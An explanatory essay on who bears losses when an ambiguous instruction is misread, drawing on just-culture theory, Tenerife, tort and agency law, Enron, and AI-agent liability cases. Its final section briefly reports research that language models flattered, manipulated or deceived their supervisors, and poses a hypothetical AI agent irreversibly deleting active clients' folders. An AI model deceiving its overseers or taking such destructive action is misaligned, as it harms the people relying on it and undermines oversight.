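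Aiyer and colleagues published a replication of the first experiment in 2023, with 692 online participants. They also found that people rated decisions more highly when the outcomes were good. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count in judging a decision, so telling investigators to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough to prevent the bias.

This is a problem for the substitution test, because colleagues who know that the firm spent $50,000 restoring active clients' folders will easily believe that they would have checked. A fairer method is to give them the manager's message and the folder list, without mentioning that anything went wrong, and ask what they would delete. Even that is imperfect in a small office, where everyone will soon have heard what happened.

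An employer may still properly consider outcomes when choosing the penalty. Rootham thought that discipline should reflect how much harm the misconduct caused, and gave considerable weight to how little Martens had caused. He considered the harm only after deciding that Martens was insubordinate. An employer that starts from the $50,000 when deciding whether there was misconduct is likely to find it even if there was none.

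### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has objected that a just culture depends more on who draws the line between honest mistakes and misconduct than on where the line is. Categories such as "negligent error" are judgements rather than facts about the employee, and managers usually make them. Under the British Airways policy, for example, the test was whether, "in the Company's opinion", a prudent employee would have taken the risk.

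The objection is especially strong when the instruction was unclear. If the accounting manager runs the investigation herself, she has to decide whether her assistant was careless or she wrote a bad message. She also knows what she meant, so her meaning will seem obvious to her, and she could honestly reach the conclusion that suits her.

Reason wrote that a no-blame culture is "neither feasible nor desirable". Some acts call for punishment, so someone has to decide which ones, and a set of questions at least makes managers give reasons that others can check. Organisations can also take part of the decision away from the manager concerned. At British Airways, technical managers discussed serious events found in flight recorder data with representatives of the pilots' union. If a crew needed to hear about an event, the union representative spoke to them and kept their names from management.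 Daugherty wanted a higher, detached official to judge disciplinary cases, and he thought nobody should judge a case in which they were also a witness.

This is a good answer for a large airline with a strong union, but it is less convincing elsewhere. Most arbitrators reject Daugherty's demand for a detached investigator, according to Labor Notes. An accounting assistant without a union may have no arbitrator to appeal to, but his firm could still ask a manager from another department to read the message before anyone decides that he should have understood it.

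### Two aircraft on one runway

The Tenerife collision shows how much investigators can miss if they look for one culprit. On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan Am Boeing 747 were on the same runway in thick fog. The KLM aircraft was waiting at one end to take off. The Pan Am aircraft was taxiing towards it and had gone past the third exit, where it was supposed to leave the runway. The controllers could not see either aircraft and had no ground radar.

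The KLM first officer told the control tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and was waiting for its clearance. The controller replied with the route to follow after take-off. This was not permission to take off, but it contained the word "take-off" and came just when the crew was expecting permission. The captain began to accelerate while the first officer was still reading the route back. The first officer ended with words that the Spanish investigators transcribed as "we are now at take-off".

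The controller thought this meant that the aircraft was in position and ready. He said "OK" and then told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off until he called. At the same moment the Pan Am crew, alarmed by what they had heard, radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and a shrill noise drowned out much of both in the KLM cockpit. A few seconds later the KLM flight engineer heard the Pan Am crew say that they would report when they were clear. He asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was off the runway, and the captain answered emphatically that it was. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

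The Spanish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the KLM captain, who had taken off without clearance and had not stopped despite signs that the runway was occupied. Dutch authorities put more emphasis on the misunderstanding between the crew and the tower. Both views have merit. "At take-off" was not a standard phrase, and "OK" could be mistaken for approval. The controller could have asked what the first officer meant, and the Pan Am crew had missed their exit. But the captain had the best opportunity to prevent the accident, because his flight engineer had raised the crucial doubt and he could have checked by radio in a few seconds.

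The first question in applying Reason's tree to the captain is whether he knowingly took off without permission. If he thought he had permission, he made an error rather than knowingly breaking a rule. He might pass the substitution test for misunderstanding the clearance, since the first officer read it back and then did not challenge him, but he would be less likely to pass it for dismissing the flight engineer's question.

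Even if he deserved blame, blaming him would not have made the radio language any clearer. Reason (2000) contrasts a "person approach", which blames individuals for inattention or forgetfulness, with a "system approach", which concentrates on the conditions in which people work and builds defences against their errors. The changes to radio phraseology after Tenerife are an example of the system approach. Controllers and pilots now say "take-off" only when a controller is giving or cancelling permission to take off, and say "departure" at other times. A pilot also has to read back a clearance to take off or to enter a runway, because "OK" or "roger" does not show what the pilot has understood.

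### Repeating the instruction

Hospitals have adopted read-back too. In a study Barenfanger and colleagues reported in 2004, laboratory staff at three healthcare organisations gave results by telephone and asked the listener to repeat them. Read-back revealed 29 errors in 822 calls, or about one in every 28. Some listeners had taken down the wrong patient's name or the wrong result, and the caller could correct them on the spot.

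An error rate of 3.5 per cent is high for information that may determine a patient's treatment, and repeating a short message takes very little effort. But the study counted only errors found during the calls. It had no comparison group without read-back, so it cannot show how many of the 29 errors would have been caught later, or how many patients they would have harmed.

Read-back works best against mishearing, because the speaker can notice a wrong name or number when the listener repeats it. It helps much less with an ambiguous message if the listener only repeats the words. If the assistant had replied, "Will do, I'll clear out the old client folders before Friday," the manager would have heard what she meant, and the assistant would still have deleted the same forty folders. The KLM first officer read back his route clearance, but that did not reveal that his captain had mistaken it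 for permission to take off.

The reply has to state what the listener is going to do. A reply such as "I'll delete every client folder created before 2020" lets the manager notice if the listener has misunderstood her. The loan broker in *Smith v. Union Savings* stated what he was going to do in his letters to the lender.

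## Dividing the loss between the one who instructs and the one who acts

The assistant never told the manager which folders he was going to delete, and she never asked, so both missed an easy chance to save the forty folders. Agency law makes it hard to account for fault on both sides. If the assistant's reading was reasonable and he had no duty to ask, the firm bears the whole $50,000. Otherwise he has breached his duty and is in principle liable for all of it. In tort law, courts can divide a loss between two careless people, and they sometimes do the same when a principal sues an agent.

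### When the principal was careless too

Under comparative fault, a court gives each careless party a percentage of the responsibility and reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's own percentage. Most US states use some version of it. In California and New York, a claimant who was 90 per cent to blame can still recover 10 per cent of the damages. Most other states bar recovery once the claimant's share of the blame reaches a threshold, usually 50 or 51 per cent. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant who was at all careless normally recovers nothing.

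Courts apply these rules to professionals as well as to drivers. In *National Surety Corp. v. Lybrand* (1939), a New York appeals court held that accountants could use a client's carelessness as a defence only if it had contributed to their failure to do the work properly. Some other states count a client's carelessness more broadly.

Suppose the accounting firm had hired an outside records company to clear out the folders. The manager's unclear message would count against the firm even under the New York rule, because it helped cause the company's mistake. The firm's failure to keep backups would not count, because it made the loss worse but did not affect how the company read the message. A state with a broader rule could count both against the firm.

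In England, the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 lets courts divide a loss, but for decades it was unclear whether the Act applied to claims for breach of contract. The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's 1988 decision in *Forsikringsaktieselskapet Vesta v Butcher*. Vesta, a Norwegian insurer, had insured a fish farm and used London brokers to pass most of the risk to reinsurers. The reinsurance required someone to watch the farm around the clock. The owner told Vesta that he could not arrange this. Vesta telephoned the brokers, but they did nothing and Vesta did not follow up. A storm then caused heavy losses, and the reinsurers refused to pay because nobody had been keeping watch.

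The trial judge, Hobhouse, found that the brokers had been careless but put 75 per cent of the blame on Vesta for not following up. The Court of Appeal agreed that he could divide the loss. Vesta won against the reinsurers anyway, so the percentages did not decide who paid. The case is remembered for Hobhouse's division of contractual duties into three categories:

- If a party promised a result and can break the promise without being careless, the claimant's own carelessness does not reduce the damages.
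- If a party promised to take care, but would have had no such duty without the contract, courts have generally not reduced the damages either.
- If a party promised to take care and the law of negligence would have required the same care anyway, the court can reduce the damages.

Most claims against a careless agent fall into the last category. But if the records company had guaranteed that no active client's folder would be lost, the manager's bad message would not reduce what the company owed, because it would have promised a result.

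### The $50,000 under each rule

Suppose a court finds the assistant's reading unreasonable and holds him 40 per cent to blame. It holds the manager 60 per cent to blame because a similar message of hers had caused trouble the year before. Her share counts as the firm's because she was acting for it. The table shows what the firm could recover under each rule. The first row gives the result if the assistant's reading had been reasonable.

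| Rule | Firm recovers | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, reasonable reading and no duty to ask | $0 | $50,000 |
| Agency law, unreasonable reading, no division | $50,000 | $0 |
| Comparative fault without a threshold | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault with a 50 or 51 per cent threshold | $0 | $50,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $50,000 |
| English law, duty of care that negligence law also imposes | $20,000 | $30,000 |
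| English law, promise of a result | $50,000 | $0 |

Comparative fault leaves the agency rule in place. A court divides the loss only if the assistant breached a duty, so an assistant who read the instruction reasonably and had no reason to ask still pays nothing. An assistant who falls slightly short would owe $50,000 under agency law alone, but with comparative fault he might owe only $10,000 or $20,000.

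A threshold makes recovery partly all-or-nothing again. If the court puts the firm's share of the fault at 49 per cent, the firm recovers $25,500, but at 51 per cent it recovers nothing, and no judge or jury can measure blame for a one-line message that precisely.

The firm's lawyers might try to avoid the reduction by arguing only that the assistant exceeded his authority, not that he was careless. On its face, an agent's duty to stay within actual authority does not depend on care, so an English court could treat it as a promise of a result and refuse to divide the loss. That would be a poor way to decide a case about ambiguity, because whether the assistant had authority depends on whether he read the message reasonably, and both claims therefore arise from the same unclear message.

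### When the property belongs to someone else

How the firm and its assistant divide the blame doesn't affect an outsider's claim against the assistant. Suppose one of the forty clients had lent the firm a hard disk, and the assistant had destroyed it along with the folders. The client could sue the assistant personally, because under § 7.01 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, a person who commits a tort remains liable for it even when acting with authority as an agent or employee.

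The assistant's innocence would not protect him either. Someone who deliberately destroys or sells another person's goods commits a tort called conversion, even if they honestly believe they are entitled to. The owner of the disk therefore has an easier claim than the client who missed a tax deadline, because the client has to prove that someone was careless. Courts disagree about whether purely digital files count as property for this purpose.

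An innocent agent who has to pay damages can often recover them from the principal. In *Adamson v Jarvis* (1827), an auctioneer sold goods on the instructions of a man who turned out not to own them. The true owner made the auctioneer pay, and the auctioneer sued the man who had instructed him. The defendant relied on a rule that one wrongdoer could not make another contribute to the damages. Chief Justice Best limited that rule to people who must have known they were acting unlawfully, and held that the auctioneer was entitled to have his loss repaid (an indemnity).

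Section 8.14 of the *Restatement* states this right more generally, requiring the principal to indemnify the agent for losses that "fairly should be borne by the principal". Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* interprets this vague phrase to mean that a principal who chooses to work through an agent, and keeps the profits of the agent's work, should also bear its foreseeable costs. The agent still has to pay the ordinary costs of being an agent, such as travelling to work. An earlier version of the *Restatement* also denied repayment to an agent who was at fault.

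The auctioneer's instructions were clear, and the only problem was that the goods belonged to someone else. If instructions are ambiguous, the agent's right to an indemnity depends largely on whether his reading was reasonable. An assistant who reasonably thought the manager wanted all the old disks destroyed was doing what the firm had authorised, so the firm should repay him. If he ignored a label with the client's name on it, the loss is at least partly his fault.

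Who ultimately pays for a mistaken demolition can depend on who made the mistake. In 2016 a company in Rowlett, Texas, tore down a tornado-damaged duplex one street away from the building it was supposed to demolish. Both had the same house number, and an employee blamed an online map that had marked the wrong address. In principle, the duplex's owner can recover without showing that the crew was careless, because the crew meant to demolish that building. The company would have a good claim for indemnity from its customer only if the customer had supplied the wrong address, not if the company had been given the right one and relied on a faulty map.

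### Why employers pay and rarely recover

A client will usually sue the firm, which is more likely to have money or insurance. Because the assistant is an employee, the firm is liable for torts he commits within the scope of his employment. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent counts as an employee if the principal is entitled to direct how the job gets done, even if the agent works for free. A principal is usually not liable for an independent contractor's torts, so a client harmed by an outside records company would normally have to sue that company, unless the firm had itself been careless or broken its contract with the client.

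The usual explanation for employer liability is that employers can prevent harm by supervising their staff. Dalley points out that this would only justify liability for poor supervision, which is ordinary negligence, but employers are liable even when they supervise well. Her own explanation is again that whoever profits from using agents should bear the foreseeable costs. Liability also needs to be limited to the scope of employment. Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, imagines a law making employers pay for torts their staff commit on a beach holiday. An employer could discourage those torts by threatening dismissal, but the law would work like a tax on hiring people.

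Once the firm has paid the client, it could in theory recover the money from the assistant. The House of Lords allowed this by three votes to two in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957). Lister, a lorry driver, had reversed his lorry into his father, who worked for the same company. The company was liable to the father, and its insurers paid him and then sued the son in the company's name. The Lords held that the son had broken an implied promise to take care at work and had to repay the money.

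Few people liked the idea that an insurer could take premiums to cover careless driving and then recover its payout from the driver. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The decision therefore remained good law but had little practical effect on most employees.

California's legislature went further in section 2802 of its Labor Code, which requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs or obeying the employer's directions. This applies even to unlawful directions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Another section makes employees liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence". An assistant who saw this month's letters in the folders and deleted them anyway would therefore have less protection than one who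 merely misread a message.

Making the agent pay is also often impractical, and Rasmusen sets the possibility aside partly because most agents are too poor or too hard to sue. The $20,000 in the table might be a large part of an office assistant's annual pay, and the firm would probably lose the goodwill of its other employees if it tried to collect. Recovering that amount from an outside company with liability insurance is much more realistic. For an employee, the percentages matter more for deciding whom to discipline or for negotiating with the firm's insurer than for recovering money.

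### What the principal contributed

California's Civil Code takes account of a principal's carelessness, but not by dividing the loss. Under § 2316, an agent has actual authority if the principal "by want of ordinary care" allows the agent to believe he has it, even if the principal didn't mean to give it.

Schauer (1950) made clear in *Columbia Outfitting Co. v. Freeman* that the agent must still believe the interpretation he acts on. Portner, the general manager of a store, wrote to a debt collector named Freeman, telling him to continue with the accounts he had begun and return "the balance". Freeman asked which accounts Portner meant, but Portner refused to explain. Freeman then asked the store's credit manager, who told him, without Portner's knowledge, to keep only the accounts on which he had already sued. Freeman returned the others, including some that Portner had wanted him to keep,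 and claimed $69,212.28 in commission under a letter the credit manager had signed.

The California Supreme Court rejected the claim. It held that the trial judge could reasonably conclude that the credit manager did not believe he had authority to promise that commission, and that Freeman at least had doubts. The store lost nothing by Portner's refusal to answer, and the court even counted it against Freeman that he had then asked someone else. That seems fair on the commission, which was a separate matter from the recall. But if the dispute had been about accounts lost through the unclear letter, the store should have borne a large share of the blame, because Portner refused to answer when he knew that Freeman did not understand him.

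Most principals don't find out they were unclear until something goes wrong. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested how well people can tell whether others have understood them. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, forty speakers each read sixteen ambiguous sentences to a listener. One was "Angela killed the man with the gun," in which either Angela or the man might have had the gun. The speaker had to convey one particular meaning, and the listener had to guess which. After each sentence, the speaker turned away so as not to see the listener's reaction.

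Speakers thought they had been understood 72 per cent of the time, but listeners got the meaning right only 61 per cent of the time. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, adds that most of the speakers' mistakes were overestimates. The rate of wrongly believing they had been understood was 46 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for wrongly believing they had not. Schonwlad describes the 46 per cent as a share of the sentences speakers thought had been understood, but it fits the other figures only as a share of the sentences listeners misunderstood.

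Another 37 people, who also knew the intended meaning, heard recordings of the speakers. They thought listeners had understood 56 per cent of the time, slightly less than the true figure. Knowing the intended meaning therefore does not fully explain why speakers overestimated how often they were understood. Keysar and Henly suggested that the effort of speaking, and the speaker's awareness of having stressed certain words, make the message seem clearer than it is.

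The difference between 72 and 61 per cent is modest, and the experimenters chose sentences that were hard to get across. But they had told the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, and the speakers could use tone of voice to make their meaning clearer. The accounting manager had no such warning and was writing an email, which has no tone of voice. The experiment supports having someone other than the writer check an important instruction, and it makes a manager's statement that "anyone would have known what I meant" weak evidence.

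The same evidence is a reason to doubt the assistant's confidence, because the listeners were as sure of themselves when they were wrong as when they were right. *Illusions of understanding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a later experiment with ambiguous Chinese phrases. Chinese listeners thought they had understood 85 per cent of the time, 41 percentage points too high, while speakers overestimated the listeners' success by 26 points. Familiarity may make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than that of a Chinese dialect, because the similar language made them more confident.

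### Instructions that suit the principal better when they are vague

Some principals may prefer not to be clear. In the autumn of 2001, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was the auditor of Enron, an American energy company heading for collapse. *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (Rehnquist, 2005) recounts that on 9 October an in-house lawyer at Andersen, Nancy Temple, noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was "highly probable". On 10 October a partner, Michael Odom, urged 89 employees at a training meeting to comply with the firm's document-retention policy. He told them that if they destroyed something under the policy and a lawsuit arrived the next day, that was "great", because the material would be "gone and irretrievable".

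Two days later Temple emailed Odom to suggest reminding the Enron team of the policy. She repeated the message on a conference call on the 20th, after Andersen had received a copy of the SEC's letter to Enron asking for documents. David Duncan, who led the team, told its members on the 23rd to comply with the policy. According to the ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos*, staff destroyed more than two tons of paper in about four weeks. Duncan sent an email headed "Stop the Shredding" on 9 November, the day the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

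"Follow the policy" could be a routine reminder to keep the files in order or a hint to get rid of the Enron papers while there was still time. The ambiguity helped anyone who meant it as a hint, because they could later say it was only a reminder.

A jury convicted Andersen under a statute that made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge's instructions let the jury convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and without linking the destruction of documents to any particular proceeding. Rehnquist wrote that people commit the crime only if they are conscious of wrongdoing and have a particular proceeding in mind, though it need not have begun. He added that managers ordinarily do nothing wrong by telling staff to follow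 a valid retention policy, even one designed partly to keep information from the government.

The Supreme Court left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent, as the New York Times reported. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* likewise notes that the decision did not settle whether the firm had behaved properly. The court also did not have to decide what a reasonable employee would have taken the reminders to mean.

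The same test would apply under agency law if Andersen had tried to blame its staff. If a sensible employee who knew about the investigation would have understood "follow the policy" as a request to shred, the shredding was authorised, however mild the words were. A principal therefore cannot escape responsibility just by hinting. Under comparative fault, someone who chose vague words on purpose could also bear a larger share of the loss than someone who never noticed a second meaning. But a manager who was deliberately vague can easily claim to have been careless.

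### Who could have avoided the mistake most cheaply

Courts could try to avoid these questions about motives and percentages by placing the loss on whichever side could have prevented the mistake more easily. Rasmusen argues that agency law mostly does this already when an agent makes an unwanted contract with an outsider. If a grocery's manager orders too much fruit, the owner must pay the supplier, because the owner chose the manager and can train, instruct and check on him. To prevent the mistake, the supplier would have to telephone the owner about every order, which would defeat the purpose of having a manager.

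Sometimes the outsider can catch the mistake more easily. Rasmusen describes an agent who offers $700 for a refrigerator advertised at $400, to get it slightly sooner. The seller knows that the agent is buying for a principal, who would not value the earlier delivery at $300. The principal should not be bound, because the seller can see that something is wrong. At $450 the seller would have much less reason to be suspicious, so the principal should bear the loss.

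Rasmusen explains that splitting every loss equally would give each side too little reason to be careful. The same is true of the accounting firm and its assistant. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing $50,000, and the only way to rule it out is for the firm to spend $3,000 compiling a list of departed clients. The list prevents an expected loss of $5,000, so it is worth making. The firm will make it if it bears the whole loss, but not if it bears half, because the list then saves it only $2,500.

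Comparative fault can avoid this problem because the shares depend on how careful each side was. If the firm knows that a court will put the whole loss on it for failing to make the list, it has a strong reason to make one. But the court must know afterwards what each side should have done and how much money or effort that would have taken. Rasmusen admits that his own approach gives the side that does not pay less reason to be careful, but he thinks it is simple enough for judges and juries to use.

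The loss is harder to assign when either side could have prevented the mistake with a few words. The manager could have written "folders of clients who have left" in a couple of seconds, whereas a question from the assistant would have cost $15. On those figures she should bear the loss, but she would have had to know that this message needed the extra words. Suppose she sends 1,000 messages a year and checking each for a second meaning takes a minute and costs $1. She would then spend $1,000 to catch the dangerous one. If the assistant makes twenty permanent deletions a year and asks before each one, the questions cost $300 in total, so he can prevent the mistake more cheaply.

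The firm might do better still by paying $120 a year for a server that keeps deleted folders for thirty days. Even with another $100 to restore the forty folders, this costs less than having the assistant ask questions. Nobody could have made this comparison from the message alone, and few offices know how many dangerous messages they send. A judge who looks only at the message that caused the trouble will also underestimate how hard it was to identify beforehand.

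Rasmusen would choose a general rule for each kind of mistake, so that people know in advance who will pay. Dalley objects that tort law uses the cheapest-avoider test to judge particular accidents, and that the test cannot justify making principals as a class bear losses they could not have prevented cheaply. Her objection holds for exceptions such as an experienced records company that sees an obvious ambiguity and says nothing. But for an office employee, a general rule that the firm pays makes sense on either view, because the firm benefits from the work and can buy the better server that the assistant can only request.

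## Who answers when the one who acts is software

Suppose the accounting manager sends her message about "old client folders" to an AI agent instead of her assistant. The firm rents the AI agent from a bookkeeping-software company, which built it on a developer's model and connected it to a storage company's server. The AI agent permanently deletes every folder created before 2020, including those of the forty active clients, and the firm loses $50,000.

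The assistant could in theory have paid part of this loss. The AI agent can't, so the loss has to fall on the firm as user, the bookkeeping-software company as deployer, the developer, or the storage company.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The assistant became the firm's agent by agreeing to act for it, but Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that software cannot consent to anything. Someone builds it, and someone else often starts it. The American Law Institute likewise explains, in a comment to § 1.04 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, that only a person who can hold rights and owe duties can be an agent, and that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

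Nobody can sue an AI agent for breach of duty, and it has no money or insurance of its own. An employee may take more care because he could lose his job, but Desai and Riedl note that software is not aware of such penalties. Developers do train models with numerical feedback, some of it negative, but Desai and Riedl think comparing this with human punishment is probably a mistake. Liability can still change how an AI agent behaves if it falls on someone who can retrain the model, limit what it may delete, or stop using it.

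A legislature could make AI agents legal persons, as companies are. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they have acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have nobody in that role. Personhood also would not provide money for compensation. If a developer could put $1,000 in an AI agent's own account and leave the agent solely liable for its mistakes, the accounting firm would still be $49,000 short.

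Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law can do without treating AI agents as legal persons. A court could instead treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to people, without giving the software any rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker, those people could include developers, deployers, integrators and users. This approach usefully separates an AI agent's legal status from who answers for it, but someone still has to decide which of these people are responsible.

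### Software as the user's instrument

The simplest choice is to hold the user responsible and treat the software as only a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, takes this approach to contracts. Under § 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote Connecticut's version as evidence that contract law has accepted such deals for decades. If the firm's AI agent orders 400 archive boxes from an automated shop at night, the firm cannot escape the order just because no one was awake to review it.

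A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he had to apply before the flight. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

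The airline also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. That argument failed too, and it is hard to see why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and does not bind any court. It concerned a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information, so the tribunal did not have to consider a misread instruction or whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

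The instrument view suits outsiders such as Moffatt, who can't know how a company set up its software. It works less well between the accounting firm and its suppliers. Agency law protects an agent who misreads an instruction only if the misreading was reasonable. If the AI agent is merely the firm's tool, that limit doesn't apply, and the firm bears the loss however absurd the misreading was, unless it can show that the tool was defective or that a supplier was careless or broke a contract. The firm therefore has less protection, at least on paper, than it had when it gave the job to the assistant.

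### Reasonable conduct without intentions

Ayres and Balkin agree that people must answer for what AI does, but they focus mainly on how to judge its actions. Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. If courts applied those rules to software, which in their view has no intentions, the people behind it might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design and use it to objective standards, usually reasonable care.

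Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers a defendant's state of mind at all. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Holding speakers to a stricter rule would deter them from saying true and useful things. Software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give those who deploy it the same latitude.

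On this approach, a court would consider what care people had taken, and would not need to find out whether the AI agent "realized" that "old" could describe the clients. The developer might have been careless if it never tested how the model handles vague requests to delete things. The bookkeeping-software company might have been careless if it gave the AI agent a permanent-deletion command when a recoverable one would have done. The firm's own care would matter too. Ayres and Balkin expect people who prompt a language model to check the answer before publishing it, but accept that users may be able to rely on better models in future. By the same reasoning, the manager has less need to word her message perfectly if the AI agent normally handles such tasks well.

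Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care when software acts, even where a human being would be liable only for recklessness or worse. One objection is that this would sometimes make software legally riskier to use than an employee. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. That argument is convincing, but it does not explain why the duty should become higher.

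It is also hard to say what reasonable care requires of each company. Ayres and Balkin discuss a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third offers to the public, and conclude that each company's duty depends on its role. That is surely right, but courts would still have to work out what each role involves.

### Agency law as a specification

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a specification for AI agents, a list of the harms a good design should prevent. They don't want courts to apply it to AI agents directly. In one of their examples, someone tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post $75. Under agency law, the question afterwards is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that spending so much was authorized, and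 the answer is probably yes. With software, a programmer could settle the matter in advance by requiring approval for anything over $100.

Desai and Riedl base much of their argument on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats in which programs send each other requests. An AI agent can't buy anything from an online shop unless the shop's system accepts its request, so the shop can require proof of identity or reject an implausible order. They also argue that programmers can make software pass information to its user and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. They want developers to train models to be loyal to the user too, because they find no counterpart to the duty of loyalty in computer science's idea of an agent.

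An AI agent may not reliably inform its user. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) cites research in which language models flattered, manipulated or deceived the people supervising them. A record of every deletion kept by a separate program would be more trustworthy than the agent's own account.

APIs are also a better safeguard for purchases than for deletions. A seller has reason to check an order because it wants to be paid. When the firm's AI agent deletes the firm's own folders, the only other party is the storage company, whose API will normally carry out any properly formatted request from an authorised account. The storage company could ask for a second confirmation or delay permanent deletion by thirty days. If it does neither, the firm can use the API's specification to work out what went wrong, but not to decide who should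 pay for the loss.

### When one AI agent instructs another

Gabison and Xian follow a task from the person who delegates it to the software that carries it out, and look for possible legal claims along the way. A firm that chooses an AI agent without reasonable care could be liable for negligent selection, as an employer could be for hiring an obviously unsuitable driver. If that AI agent gives part of the job to another AI agent, an injured outsider is more likely to accuse the firm of negligent supervision. Either claim might help the client who paid a $4,000 tax penalty because her folder was gone.

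Choosing carefully is harder with software. Gabison and Xian cite a 2023 study in which language models behaved differently when researchers repeated or reworded the same prompt. Current models may well be more consistent, but the manager still has less reason for confidence after an AI agent has handled the same message ten times without trouble than after the assistant has.

The supplier's liability depends partly on whether an AI agent is a product or a service. In US law, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a service provider is usually liable only for carelessness. Software has features of both. Gabison and Xian think AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which would favour a negligence rule. They also explain that many scholars prefer strict product liability because users can rarely tell whether an AI agent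 has a dangerous flaw, and often couldn't fix one if they found it, so the supplier can usually prevent the accident more easily.

Suppliers can reply that they do not know what their customers will do. The developer does not know whether a particular accounting firm keeps backups, and the firm could have bought them for $120 a year. Gabison and Xian suggest that suppliers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislatures and courts have made clear who is liable when no contract does so.

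A chain of AI agents can also hide the ambiguity. Suppose the first AI agent reads the manager's message and tells a second one to "delete all client folders created before 2020". This instruction is clear, and the second AI agent follows it exactly. Anyone who looks only at the last step will find no misunderstanding, and the company that supplied the second AI agent has a good defence. To find the mistake, an investigator needs a record of what the first AI agent received and what it passed on.

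### A software company as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants argue that a company became an employer's agent by supplying software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, under discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents as well as the employer.

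In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on discriminatory effects to continue. She wrote that, on Mobley's account, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

The alleged agent is Workday itself, which has assets and can agree to act for its customers, so the case avoids the problem that software cannot consent. It is less clear that employers control Workday, since they can't see how its software ranks people. Chang answers that employers can still switch features off, override results or end the contract, and that a principal who seldom uses a right of control still has it. Chang would not extend the theory to a company that only supplies a tool, such as a database without scoring.

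Judge Lin has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. In one, Workday opposed a class action that it said could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asked the judge to break up the group in the age discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

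A bookkeeping-software company whose AI agent decides which folders are "old" looks more like Workday than like a database supplier. But Mobley relies on discrimination statutes, which do not help the accounting firm that lost its files. The firm would have to show that the company had agreed to act on the firm's behalf and under the firm's control. Showing this could also hurt the firm, because the company would then gain the protection of *Ireland v Livingston*. If sorting by date was reasonable and the company had no reason to ask, the firm would bear the whole $50,000.

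### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (passed as AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

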